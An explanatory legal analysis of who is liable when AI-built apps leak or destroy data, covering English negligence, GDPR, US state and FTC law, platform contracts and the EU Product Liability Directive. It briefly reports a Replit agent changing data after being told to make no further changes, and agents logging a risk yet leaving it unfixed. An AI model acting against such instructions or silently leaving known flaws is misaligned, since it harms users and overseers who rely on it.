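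These conclusions are predictions based on cases about handles, glass and screws. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which examines how English law applies to technology, consulted until February 2026 on a draft statement about liability for harm from AI, according to Robolawyer (2026). The statement was also meant to predict how existing law, including negligence, would apply. Judging by the older cases, a court is very unlikely to excuse a builder simply because she did not understand the code. It is less clear whether the court would expect her to have written a database rule or only to have recognised that she needed help.

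### What negligence does not pay for

The people in those cases were physically injured, whereas a stolen diary mostly causes distress or financial loss. English negligence law does not compensate distress unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court dismissed a negligence claim by a customer of a hacked electronics retailer, partly for that reason and partly because data protection law already covered the retailer's security duties. The court also rejected his claim for breach of confidence, because the retailer had failed to keep the hackers out but had not disclosed anything itself.

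American claimants face the economic loss rule (see the next section). Musser (2025) observes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that tort law generally does not require developers to compensate people for economic injuries caused by bad code.

Negligence is therefore more useful to a patient in the physiotherapist's other scenario, in which an attacker deletes the diaries. A patient hurt by the wrong exercises has a bodily injury, and the claim resembles Newman's. When diaries are copied in Europe, data protection law is much more useful than negligence.

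### The builder as controller

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in a similar form, applies to amateurs and professionals alike. Its one broad exemption for private individuals, in Article 2, is for "a purely personal or household activity", which includes a couple's own holiday planner but not an app for patients or paying customers.

The hard cases are hobby projects. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish church, made web pages at home about her fellow parishioners and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the same household exemption, then in the GDPR's predecessor, did not cover putting such information on the internet for anyone to read. It also counted the foot injury as health data, which gets extra protection. The exemption probably would not cover a hobbyist who publishes a neighbourhood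 directory either. The answer is less clear if the hobbyist meant the app for family and the platform's default opened it to everyone. The exemption would not protect the platform, because the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household activities.

Outside the household, the builder will usually be the controller even if someone else runs the software, because she decides what data to collect and why. During the pandemic, a Lithuanian public health centre commissioned a mobile app from a private company, which handled the data. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the centre could still be a controller if it had helped determine the app's purposes and means. A person who describes an app to an agent and then publishes it has at least that much control over the app.

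Article 32 requires her to take security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the kind of data, but it does not list the builder's skill as a factor. Article 25 requires her to build data protection into the design and to ensure that, by default, personal data are not open to an indefinite number of people without the individual's involvement. A diary table that any stranger can read is close to what Article 25 is meant to prevent.

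However, Article 25 binds controllers, not the makers of the tools they use. The GDPR's preamble says only that these makers should be encouraged to consider data protection. So if a platform makes apps public by default and its customer doesn't notice, the customer has breached the article, even though the platform chose the default.

### Telling people about a leak

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people too, without undue delay. A breach includes the loss or destruction of data as well as theft, so a deleted table of diary entries counts. A table left open to the public is arguably only a vulnerability if no outsider has accessed it, but if a stranger reads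 even one row, that is unauthorised access, even if the stranger is a well-meaning researcher.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the change, and the 72-hour limit applies until it takes effect. A builder would get an extra day but would usually still have to report leaked health notes. The proposal does not rewrite the security duties in Articles 25 and 32 or the right to compensation in Article 82.

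### Compensation for fear

Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller. The claimant has to show that a breach caused the damage. The Court of Justice has ruled that the damage need not be serious, but that a breach without any damage is not enough.

In 2019 hackers took data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. One of those people claimed compensation because she feared that someone would misuse her data, though nobody had yet done so. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that such fear can count as damage. It also held that a successful attack does not in itself prove poor security, but that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. In negligence, by contrast, the claimant usually has to prove carelessness.

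The fear of misuse must have some basis. A month later, the same court considered the case of a German shop that had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and recovered it within about half an hour. It held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough for compensation when nobody has read the data.

Courts may award little for worry alone. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for a Facebook user who lost control of their data when it was scraped. At that rate, 300 patients would be owed €30,000 in total. Leaked notes about painkillers and a concealed injury might justify a larger award than a leaked phone number.

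A controller can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for what happened. A builder might try to prove this by showing that she asked for a private diary and the agent built one that wasn't private. This defence would probably fail. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that a controller can't avoid liability merely by blaming a person who acted under its authority, and there seems to be little reason to treat a builder more leniently for blaming software she chose.

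### When the platform shares the duties

Under the GDPR, a processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. Joint controllers decide together why and how to use the data. The platform's role can depend on how the builder set up the app.

| Arrangement | Likely roles for the diary data |
|---|---|
| The platform hosts the app and its database | Builder is controller, platform is processor |
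| The builder connects her own Supabase account | Builder is controller, Supabase is processor; the platform is a processor only for data its agent or hosting handles |
| The platform uses entries for its own purposes, such as improving its products | Platform is a controller for that use |
| The platform and builder settle the purposes and means together | Joint controllers |

Most platforms that merely host the data will be processors rather than joint controllers, even though their agents choose the database, the login and the access rules. European regulators accept that a processor may choose technical details, including many security measures, without becoming a controller. The Court of Justice has read joint control broadly, and in 2018 it held that the operator of a Facebook fan page shared control with Facebook. But Facebook used the visitors' data for its own advertising business,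 whereas a platform ordinarily has no purpose of its own for processing Anna's pain scores.

A processor has its own duties to secure the data it handles and to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. If the processor and the builder are both responsible for the harm, Anna can claim the full amount from either, which could matter greatly if the builder has no money. Whoever pays can then recover the other's share.

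However, writing a faulty database rule may not breach the GDPR, because the agent has not yet handled any patient's data. If the company that provides the agent also hosts the open database, Anna can argue that it failed in its own duty to secure the data. If the database is in the builder's Supabase account, that company may have no GDPR duty towards her.

### What American law requires

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Every state requires notice after certain data breaches, but the laws cover different data. A leak of a pain diary without a bank or identity number would not trigger all of them. Since January 2026 California has generally required businesses to notify people within 30 days of discovering a breach.

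Many states also require reasonable security. New York's SHIELD Act lets a small business choose safeguards that suit its size and the sensitivity of its data. The state's attorney general enforces that duty, and individuals can't sue under it. California's consumer privacy law lets people claim fixed sums of roughly $100 to $800 each after some breaches, but it applies mainly to businesses with large revenues or a lot of personal data, so it doesn't cover most lone builders.

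The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats poor security as an unfair business practice if it causes substantial harm, consumers couldn't reasonably avoid that harm, and no benefit outweighs it. The FTC brought a case against Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad, over inadequately tested code. Nomad ran a "bridge" for moving digital assets between blockchains. In June 2022 it released an update that made the bridge accept requests it should have rejected. Hackers began exploiting the flaw on 1 August and took about $186 million within hours. Users permanently lost more than $100 million of that.

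According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc.*, Nomad's tests mostly covered the "happy path": they checked whether valid requests worked but not whether invalid ones failed. A builder who tests her app by clicking through it does the same. The FTC also faulted Nomad for having no clear process for receiving vulnerability reports, which many small apps also lack. Nomad's chief executive had privately described the product as a free interface that might have bugs, while the company's advertising called it secure. The FTC charged Nomad with misleading users and with unfair security practices.

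Nomad agreed to return money to users and set up a security programme but neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025). The proposed order would also require periodic outside assessments and last ten years, Inside Privacy reported. The FTC accepted it subject to final approval after a public comment period, according to the agency's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on whether happy-path testing is unfair in itself.

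Nomad is also an imperfect guide for builders because it employed engineers, who had warned its executives about the lack of testing. A lone builder has no engineers, but she can get a similar warning from a platform's scan. If she sees a critical finding and presses "Publish anyway", the platform may have a record of that warning.

The FTC brings few such cases, and patients can't sue under the statute it enforces. They may also have trouble suing in federal court under other laws, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021) that the risk of future harm alone does not entitle someone to damages there. An American may therefore get no damages for the kind of fear that European law compensates.

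### Blaming the AI in California

Under California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A builder has used an AI, so she can't defend herself by saying that the agent left out the rule on its own initiative.

The ban is narrow, or "narrow but targeted", as the law firm Baker Botts puts it. It creates no new duty, and claimants still have to prove negligence or another wrong. The builder may still argue that she could not have foreseen the flaw, that it did not cause the harm, or that someone else was also at fault, including the platform for carelessly selling her an agent that produces such flaws. But she can't blame the agent's autonomy, and neither can the platform, because it developed or modified the AI.

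Sharing fault with the platform might reduce what the builder pays by less than she expects. Suppose the deleted diary leads to an injury with $10,000 in medical bills and $20,000 in damages for pain, and a jury finds her 30% at fault and the platform 70%. In California, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages for pain, so she owes $6,000 of the $20,000. But the patient may collect the entire $10,000 for medical bills from either defendant. The builder could have to pay $16,000 and then try to recover $7,000 from the platform.

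AB 316 probably changes the outcome of few cases against builders. California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", as the Legislature noted in its analysis of the bill. The law firm McDonald Hopkins writes in *Vibe coding, Real liability* that AI authorship is unlikely to be a meaningful defence for American businesses in general, because courts and regulators look at whether security was reasonable rather than who wrote the code.

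### Hobbyists, sole traders, founders and employees

The duties described so far may fall on a company or an employer instead of the individual who wrote the prompts.

| Builder | Who normally pays | Is the builder's own money at risk? | Controller under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | The builder | Yes | Nobody if the app is purely for the household; otherwise the builder |
| Sole trader | The builder | Yes | The builder |
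| Company founder | The company | Sometimes | The company |
| Employee building for work | The employer | Seldom in practice | The employer |

Being unpaid gives a hobbyist little protection. Cooper and Cogan, for example, were householders repairing their own doors. But most American data-security statutes apply only to businesses, and a hobby app rarely holds anything that could cause bodily injury, so in practice a hobbyist faces less legal risk than a sole trader.

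The law does not separate a sole trader's business property from her private property, so a judgment can reach her savings. Insurance may help, though McDonald Hopkins warns that insurers may question claims about AI-built apps if security was weak. *Building* described an accountant who ran his own construction work without property insurance. He told an injured visitor to accept that he was "a man of straw". His profession did not excuse him from site safety, but his lack of insurance was a practical problem for the injured man.

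A founder is not normally liable for a company's debts, which is the main reason to form one. In the United States, however, people remain liable for their own wrongs even when they commit them for a company. A founder who personally directed the agent, saw a warning and published the app anyway would be an obvious person to sue. English courts are more reluctant to hold directors personally liable, particularly for financial losses. Regulators can also pursue individuals. After a breach at the alcohol-delivery company Drizly exposed data on about 2.5 million people, the FTC issued an order that bound the company's chief executive personally and also applied to some of his later companies.

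LA Weekly's *With Great Vibe Comes Great Responsibility* describes a developer who released a contract-reviewing app as a side project, had a data breach and was then sued. The developer had no insurance or protective terms of service, and described being "apparently personally exposed". The article doesn't name the developer or the court, and it promotes insurers and company-formation services, so it is weak evidence that such lawsuits are happening.

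Employers are liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work. If the video tool that the Thoughtworks marketer vibe coded had leaked data, the claims would have gone to Thoughtworks. This liability does not extend to an employee who acts for private ends. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee with a grudge who published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. Someone who builds an unapproved app to work faster is still doing the employer's work, so a ban on such tools would probably not protect an employer that failed to enforce it.

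### The physiotherapist's patients

Suppose a researcher emails the physiotherapist at 9 a.m. on a Monday to say he has read her diary table using the public key. If she practises in the EU, she has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify the authority. She should also tell her patients promptly, because leaked health notes put them at high risk. She still has both duties after she closes the table.

If patients claim compensation, she has to prove that her security was appropriate. Scan results and her conversations with the agent would help if they showed she had asked for privacy and fixed every warning. She would probably still lose, because row rules are a basic, free protection and the data were about health. Her efforts would count for more with the authority, which can fine only for intentional or negligent breaches and can reprimand an individual instead if a fine would be a disproportionate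 burden.

Anna can claim for her fear if she has some real reason for it. Ben can also claim lost wages, but only if he can show that his employer learned about the injury from the leak and not from a colleague. The husband mentioned in another patient's note has no contract with the physiotherapist, but the note contains his personal data, so he too can claim under the GDPR.

In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies if she sends claims to insurers electronically. It would require her to have a special agreement with any company that stores patient records for her. Without one, she could have broken the law as soon as the first patient wrote an entry, even if nothing leaked. If records did leak, she would have at most 60 days to notify patients.

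California's medical confidentiality law also lets a patient claim $1,000 from a health professional who negligently releases medical information, without proving actual loss. For 300 patients that would be $300,000, compared with €30,000 in the German illustration. But in a 2014 ruling on the theft of a computer holding about four million patients' records from the healthcare group Sutter Health, a California appeal court held that patients must show that someone actually viewed their information. If the physiotherapist's database kept no record of who read which rows, most of her Californian patients might be unable to prove that. In Europe, the same missing record would make it harder for her to argue that patients' fears were groundless.

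## Can the maker of the AI tool be made to pay under American law?

The Californian illustration, in which a jury put 70% of the fault on the platform, depends on someone being able to sue the platform successfully. The physiotherapist and Anna might both try. The physiotherapist has a contract with the platform that strictly limits what she can claim. Anna has no contract, so she hasn't accepted those limits, but she has to persuade a court that the platform owed her a duty of care. As of March 2026, according to Oxford Political Review, no court had faced a case about harm from vibe-coded software, so both would have to argue from cases about other technology.

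### What the builder accepts when she signs up

Under Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 15 August, the service and everything its AI writes come "as is". Lovable does not guarantee that they are secure, and it makes the customer "solely responsible" for reviewing and validating the output. Unless the law forbids that limit, Lovable pays no more than the customer paid it in the previous twelve months, so the limit is zero on the free plan. A physiotherapist who pays $25 a month could recover at most $300, or $1 for each of her 300 patients.

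The physiotherapist may also have to cover Lovable's costs and damages. Customers agree to indemnify the company in this way when someone else brings a claim against it arising from any "Customer Data" they provide. Lovable defines that term to include the apps they create. If Anna sued Lovable over a database rule that its agent wrote, Lovable could argue that the physiotherapist must pay. The physiotherapist could reply that she did not "provide" code that the agent generated.

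Her diary weakens her position further. Lovable forbids customers from putting health records covered by HIPAA, or other sensitive data, into the service unless their plan or a written agreement allows it. Customers who do so anyway must cover any claims that result.

Replit has separate contracts for consumers and businesses. According to ConductAtlas' *Replit Terms of Service* (2026), a machine-written record of changes, the consumer contract has required individual arbitration of disputes since 3 August unless the customer opts out in writing within 30 days. ConductAtlas also reports that this contract limits customers to personal, non-commercial use and excludes liability even for direct losses.

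A physiotherapist's booking app is commercial, so it falls under Replit's business contract. In that contract, Replit (2026) warrants that its platform will work materially as its documentation describes. The documentation describes an agent that cannot change the live database, so if the agent deleted live records, the physiotherapist would have a claim, limited to twelve months' fees. But she must defend Replit against claims that her use of the platform "harms a third party", and the clause makes no exception for harm that Replit's agent caused.

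In its guide to responsibilities, Replit accepts responsibility for writing the code but leaves the customer to check that it is correct and secure. It advises customers to "read what it wrote", especially the parts that handle logins and data. A builder who cannot read code cannot follow that advice. Replit also accepts responsibility for backing up the databases it manages, which would matter if someone deleted the diaries.

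Lovable has contracts with the companies that trained the models it uses, but a builder on Lovable does not. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business that uses Claude must judge for itself whether the output suits its purpose. Anthropic caps its liability at that business's fees for the previous twelve months. That cap could be high for a large platform, but Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, so a platform that had compensated Anna might recover little of it from Anthropic.

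OpenAI is both a model developer and a platform, because ChatGPT users can now publish web apps, called Sites. The *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026) supplement OpenAI's general contract. OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* tells builders to review a Site before publishing and holds them responsible for it. OpenAI also names the builder as the controller of visitors' data and bars protected health information from Sites.

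The table compares the companies' standard business contracts. The OpenAI column combines the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers, which sets out its liability, with its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November.

| | Lovable | Replit | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about how well the service works | None | Works materially as documented | None | Works materially as documented |
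| Who must check the output | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Most the company will normally pay | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, but no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Defends customers against copyright claims over output | No | Yes | Yes, for paid use | Yes |
| Defends customers against claims over insecure code | No | No | No | No |
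| Claims that customers must cover | Misuse, breaking the law, content and customer data | Illegal use, or use that harms a third party | Customer's inputs, forbidden uses | Customer's apps and content, forbidden uses |

Three of the four companies will defend a business customer if someone claims that the AI's output infringes copyright, but none extends the promise to security. OpenAI withdraws the copyright promise from customers who ignored its safety features, and Anthropic withdraws it if the claim arises from combining Claude's output with other companies' technology. Lovable's standard terms don't pass Anthropic's promise on to Lovable's own customers. For enterprise customers, Lovable's *Product Terms* add a warranty that the software will substantially match its specifications, but Lovable still disclaims liability for lost data and bugs.

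### When courts enforce these terms

American courts usually hold a customer to a contract, even if she didn't read it, when she had clear notice of the terms and did something to accept them, such as ticking a box. They can refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable, but generally only if the company got her agreement unfairly and the term is unfairly one-sided. A builder could argue that her agreement was obtained unfairly because she had no chance to negotiate. But Musser reports that courts routinely enforce software companies' disclaimers even in take-it-or-leave-it contracts, often without examining closely whether they are fair.

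The kind of loss also matters. Courts often apply the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, to packaged software. The Code presumes that excluding compensation for bodily injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but not that excluding compensation for business losses is. The physiotherapist's losses would mostly be refunds, lost customers and payments to patients, so the presumption would not help her.

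A contract cannot excuse some kinds of conduct. California's Civil Code has long barred people from using a contract to avoid responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In April 2025 the state's Supreme Court held, in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw*, that this also bars a company from capping damages for wilful injury. Many states also refuse to enforce limits on liability for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). Delaware, whose law Lovable chose for its contract, usually enforces the terms that parties signed but does not let a company use them to avoid liability for its own deliberate lies.

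The indemnities may protect platforms less than their wording suggests. Courts in many states won't make a customer pay for the other party's own negligence unless the contract clearly requires it. California law governs Replit's business contract, and courts there have often declined to read a general indemnity as covering the active negligence of the company it protects. A platform would also gain little from an indemnity if the builder had no assets to collect.

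A builder could try to avoid these limits by proving that the platform broke a specific promise about security, but that would be unusual. Musser observes that very few vendors give a warranty of security, and cites a 2008 survey of the case law that found no reported decision clearly holding a software vendor liable for breaking an express warranty.

### What Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike allows

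Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike is the best recent guide to what a customer can claim despite such a contract, though Delta is a much larger customer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Musser puts the total losses at about $10 billion. Delta cancelled some 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500 million, and sued in Georgia.

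CrowdStrike argued that the dispute should be governed by the contract, which limited what it owed. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta continue with three claims that go beyond breach of contract.

| Claim | What Delta alleged | What a builder might need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer | The platform failed to take even slight care |
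| Computer trespass | The update entered computers on which Delta had turned off automatic updates | The agent changed or deleted data without permission |
| Fraud, in a narrowed form | CrowdStrike falsely promised not to create an unauthorised "back door" | The platform made a promise about security that it knew was false |

Gross negligence would be hard to prove against a platform that scans every app, because a quick scan, even if inadequate, is still some care. A builder's best evidence would be the agent's logs, which may show that it noted a risk and left it unfixed, as sometimes happened in the replay by Deng and colleagues. It is an open question whether a court would treat what an agent wrote in a log as something the company knew.

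Trespass fits better when an agent destroys data. Lemkin told Replit's agent to make no further changes, much as Delta had switched off automatic updates. But Delta relied on a Georgia statute, and other states define computer trespass differently. Many of these laws also require intent, and the platform could argue that it never intended the agent to act against a user's instructions.

The judge ruled only that Delta could continue its case. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that even a win would bring Delta no more than single-digit millions of dollars. A builder with a $300 cap and no legal department would probably find it too expensive to get as far as Delta has.

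### Why Anna's loss usually counts as financial

Anna never agreed to a $300 cap, so the platform cannot use it against her. Her claim is still difficult because American negligence law treats physical harm and financial loss very differently. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury normally owes others reasonable care, but as Musser explains, there is no general duty to avoid accidentally causing others financial loss. This principle, called the economic loss rule, usually bars a negligence claim unless the same carelessness also injured the claimant or damaged her property.

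A leak seldom injures anyone physically. It usually leads to fraud, to time and money spent guarding against fraud and, in Ben's case, to lost wages. Courts treat these as financial losses. Musser puts deleted information and computer shutdowns in the same category. Anna's distress is not a financial loss, but courts restrict negligence claims for distress alone under separate rules, so such claims seldom succeed.

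Courts justify the rule differently for strangers and for parties to a contract. Between strangers, they fear that a brief mistake could create unlimited liability. That fear has some basis for a platform. Multiplying the earlier rough estimate of 12,000 leaking Lovable apps by invented figures of 300 people per app and $500 of harm per person gives $1.8 billion. Where there is a contract, courts say that the two sides should settle in advance who bears a financial loss, and that a negligence claim would let one of them escape the bargain.

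Neither reason fits Anna well. She had no chance to bargain with the platform, so a court would not be rescuing her from a bad deal. The total could be very large, but the possible claimants are limited to the people named in the exposed database.

New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1985. A chemical leak at a rail yard had forced People Express, an airline, out of its terminal at Newark airport for twelve hours. The airline had lost only money, but the court let it sue because the railway could have foreseen harm to a specific group of neighbours that included the airline. Other states have narrowed the rule in different ways. Florida has confined it to product liability cases since 2013. Musser notes that after hackers stole customers' card details from the retailer Target, a federal judge examined the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not on its face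 bar the customers' claims in six of them.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further in *Dittman v UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen data on about 62,000 employees of UPMC, a medical group, and used some of it to file false tax returns. The court held that an employer that collects and stores such data must take reasonable care of it, and that the employees could sue for purely financial losses. Anna could use this case against a platform that hosts her diary. It would help her much less if the physiotherapist had connected her own Supabase account, because the platform would then have written the faulty rule without storing the data. Her case also differs because UPMC required its employees to hand over their information, while the platform asked Anna for nothing.

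Delta's passengers were in much the same position as Anna, since they had no contract with the company whose software disrupted their journeys. Some of them sued CrowdStrike in a federal court in Texas, which dismissed the case in June 2025. The judge relied on a federal law that stops states from regulating airline services, so the ruling doesn't settle what a software company owes to its customers' customers.

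### When someone is physically hurt

The legal position changes if an attacker deletes the diaries and a patient is injured by exercises that the physiotherapist would not otherwise have set. Musser lists three cases in which courts accepted that faulty software could lead to liability for physical harm. In one, a heart monitor malfunctioned and burned a patient's heart. In another, a computer chip made a truck stall at a junction. In the third, parents blamed the software in a baby monitor for failing to sound an alarm before their child died. They lost because their experts' evidence about the software was too weak, but the court accepted that a better-supported claim could go ahead.

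An injured patient would have an easier technical point to prove. An expert could send the database a request without logging in and show that it let a stranger delete the table. But the patient would also have to prove that the missing access rule caused the injury, and the platform would blame the criminal who deleted the records and the physiotherapist who carried on treating without them. Courts can still hold a company liable when someone else's crime was a foreseeable result of its carelessness, and access rules exist to stop strangers from tampering with data.

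In the three cases, the software was part of a physical device. Web apps rarely control anything physical, so for most of them the economic loss rule blocks nearly all negligence claims. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls this software's "liability wall". He adds that lawyers have struggled to define what care a software developer should take, which makes negligence hard to prove even where a claim is possible.

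Courts could extend the law without an act of Congress. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers of general-purpose models should owe a duty of care for financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. An agent that destroys a database after an order to stop might meet that test, but one that forgets an access rule probably would not. He also suggests letting a claimant reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. A login page that accepts any password is a plausible example. These are proposals for judges, not current law.

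### When a court treats software as a product

A patient might not have to prove carelessness in the usual way if the agent or the app counted as a defective product. American courts have traditionally treated only physical things as products. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters who had relied on an encyclopaedia needed liver transplants after eating a poisonous species. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one.

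Judges now tend to look at the feature that caused the harm instead of classifying all software together. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed to the extent that they were about the app's design, not the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

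The component claim is the most relevant to model developers. A patient could argue that Claude or GPT is a component of the platform's agent, and that the agent is a machine that produces defective apps. But a component's supplier is normally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the final product. Anthropic could respond that its model writes safe code much more often when a platform instructs it properly.

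Another dispute is whether the product is the agent or the app. A platform sells the same agent to everyone, so the agent resembles mass-produced goods. The diary app was made to the physiotherapist's description, and courts have often treated custom software as a service rather than a product. Anna would do better to argue that the agent was defective, but it was the app that exposed her.

If she got past that problem, "strict" liability would be less strict than it sounds. As Ball notes, the American Law Institute recommended in its 1998 guidance to judges that they weigh a design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. A claimant then usually has to show that a safer design was practicable. The replay by Deng and colleagues would be useful evidence of that, because security instructions in the harness prevented many of the flaws.

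Social media companies have faced similar claims. Snap offered a filter that showed how fast the user was moving, and the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash alleged that it encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled only that the parents could continue their suit, so Ball overstates the result in describing Snap as having been found liable. The court held that section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, did not cover Snap's own design. A platform whose agent wrote the faulty code would have trouble using that protection for the same reason. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over the design of their apps and awarded damages to a young woman who said they had harmed her mental health as a child.

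These claimants alleged deaths or serious harm to health. Someone whose diary leaked cannot simply claim for a lost job instead, because product liability has its own economic loss rule. Treating the agent as a product would therefore help the patient with the injured back far more than it would help Ben.

### Promises of security and the FTC

The FTC doesn't face these obstacles, because it can act against a company without showing a contract or physical injury. Its case against GoDaddy is more relevant to the platforms than its case against Nomad, because GoDaddy hosts websites for millions of small businesses.

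The FTC alleged that GoDaddy had advertised secure hosting while neglecting basic protections since 2018, including keeping proper track of its equipment and software updates and adequately monitoring its systems for attacks. Intruders got into its hosting service several times between 2019 and 2022, reached customers' websites and data, and redirected some visitors to malicious sites. The FTC thus counted harm to people who had merely visited a customer's website, which is Anna's position.

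The FTC's final order of May 2025 bars GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security and requires it to run a full security programme, which an outside assessor must review every two years. The order included no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks the order.

GoDaddy's alleged failures were in its own hosting service, so the order is a good precedent for a fault like the one that opened Lovable's projects to other users in 2026, but a weaker one for a bad rule in a single customer's app. The FTC would probably judge a case about such a rule by looking at what the platform had told the builder. If the platform reported that an app had no security issues after a scan that could not detect a broken login check, that message might be misleading even if the terms of service warn that nothing is guaranteed,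 because the FTC does not normally let small print correct a misleading impression.

The FTC brings few such cases, but Musser notes that its settlements have required a fairly consistent minimum of security. However, an order like the FTC's against GoDaddy does not compensate anyone.

### The AI LEAD Act and federal override

A bill in Congress would remove several of the obstacles. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court.

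| Provision of the bill | What it might change for the diary app |
|---|---|
| Developers are liable for defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products | Anna would have a claim that does not depend on a contract |
| Harm includes financial injury and mental anguish | The economic loss rule would no longer block most claims over leaks |
| Deployers, who put an AI system to use, can be liable if they substantially modify it or intentionally misuse it | A builder who used the agent as intended would have some protection under this law |
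| Companies may not use contracts to waive liability | A $300 cap would not limit a claim under the bill |

Anna's claim would still be open to dispute under the bill. Its sponsors had in mind AI systems that directly cause harm, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, but the diary app may contain no AI. Anna would have to show that an AI system caused her harm by writing ordinary software that later exposed her, and the platform would reply that the physiotherapist chose to publish the app.

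For Oxford Political Review, the deeper problem is that nobody can prove a defect in a system nobody understands. That is a reasonable worry about an AI that decides who gets a loan, but it is much less serious for a missing access rule, because anyone who can send a request to the database can demonstrate the defect.

Neither the Senate nor the House appears to have passed the bill. Unless both pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

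President Trump's administration has pushed in the other direction, towards overriding state law with federal law, known as federal pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to draft a federal law overriding many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state's law by itself, and Congress has so far passed no general override.

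The effect on Anna would depend on the wording. The 2025 ban would have stopped states from creating special liability rules for AI but spared general laws that also cover other technology. It could have struck down AB 316, California's rule against blaming an AI's autonomy, while leaving an injured patient an ordinary negligence claim. A broader federal law could remove the negligence claim too, and if Congress didn't replace it, the patient could recover only what the physiotherapist could pay.

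## Who counts as the manufacturer under Europe's new product liability rules?

An American patient who sues a platform usually has to prove that it was careless. From 9 December 2026, European Union law will no longer require that proof for software, because the Product Liability Directive extends strict product liability to it. That liability falls on the manufacturer, but several parties could count as the manufacturer of an app like the physiotherapist's. The Directive also allows compensation for only a few kinds of harm, which don't include a leak by itself.

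### When and where the rules apply

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that a business first supplies or uses in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* still gives that date. The 1985 directive covers only products launched before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered products launched on that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May.

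An app that the physiotherapist published in November stays under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A substantial modification can bring it under the new ones. Unless product safety rules set another test, a change is substantial if it alters what the product does in a way its maker did not foresee in the risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. Adding a pain diary to a booking page would probably qualify, but changing the colours would not.

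The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 states in June and found that only Hungary had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), which also found that Austria's parliament still had no bill five days before the deadline. Januschewsky is an Austrian communications specialist, not a lawyer, and builds his own apps with Claude Code.

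| Member states | Progress | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Law passed on 16 December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Germany | Law passed on 8 October 2026 and published on 27 October | December 2026 |
| Austria | Consultation on a draft ended on 12 November; no bill in parliament | December 2026 |
| Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Drafts available | June 2026 |
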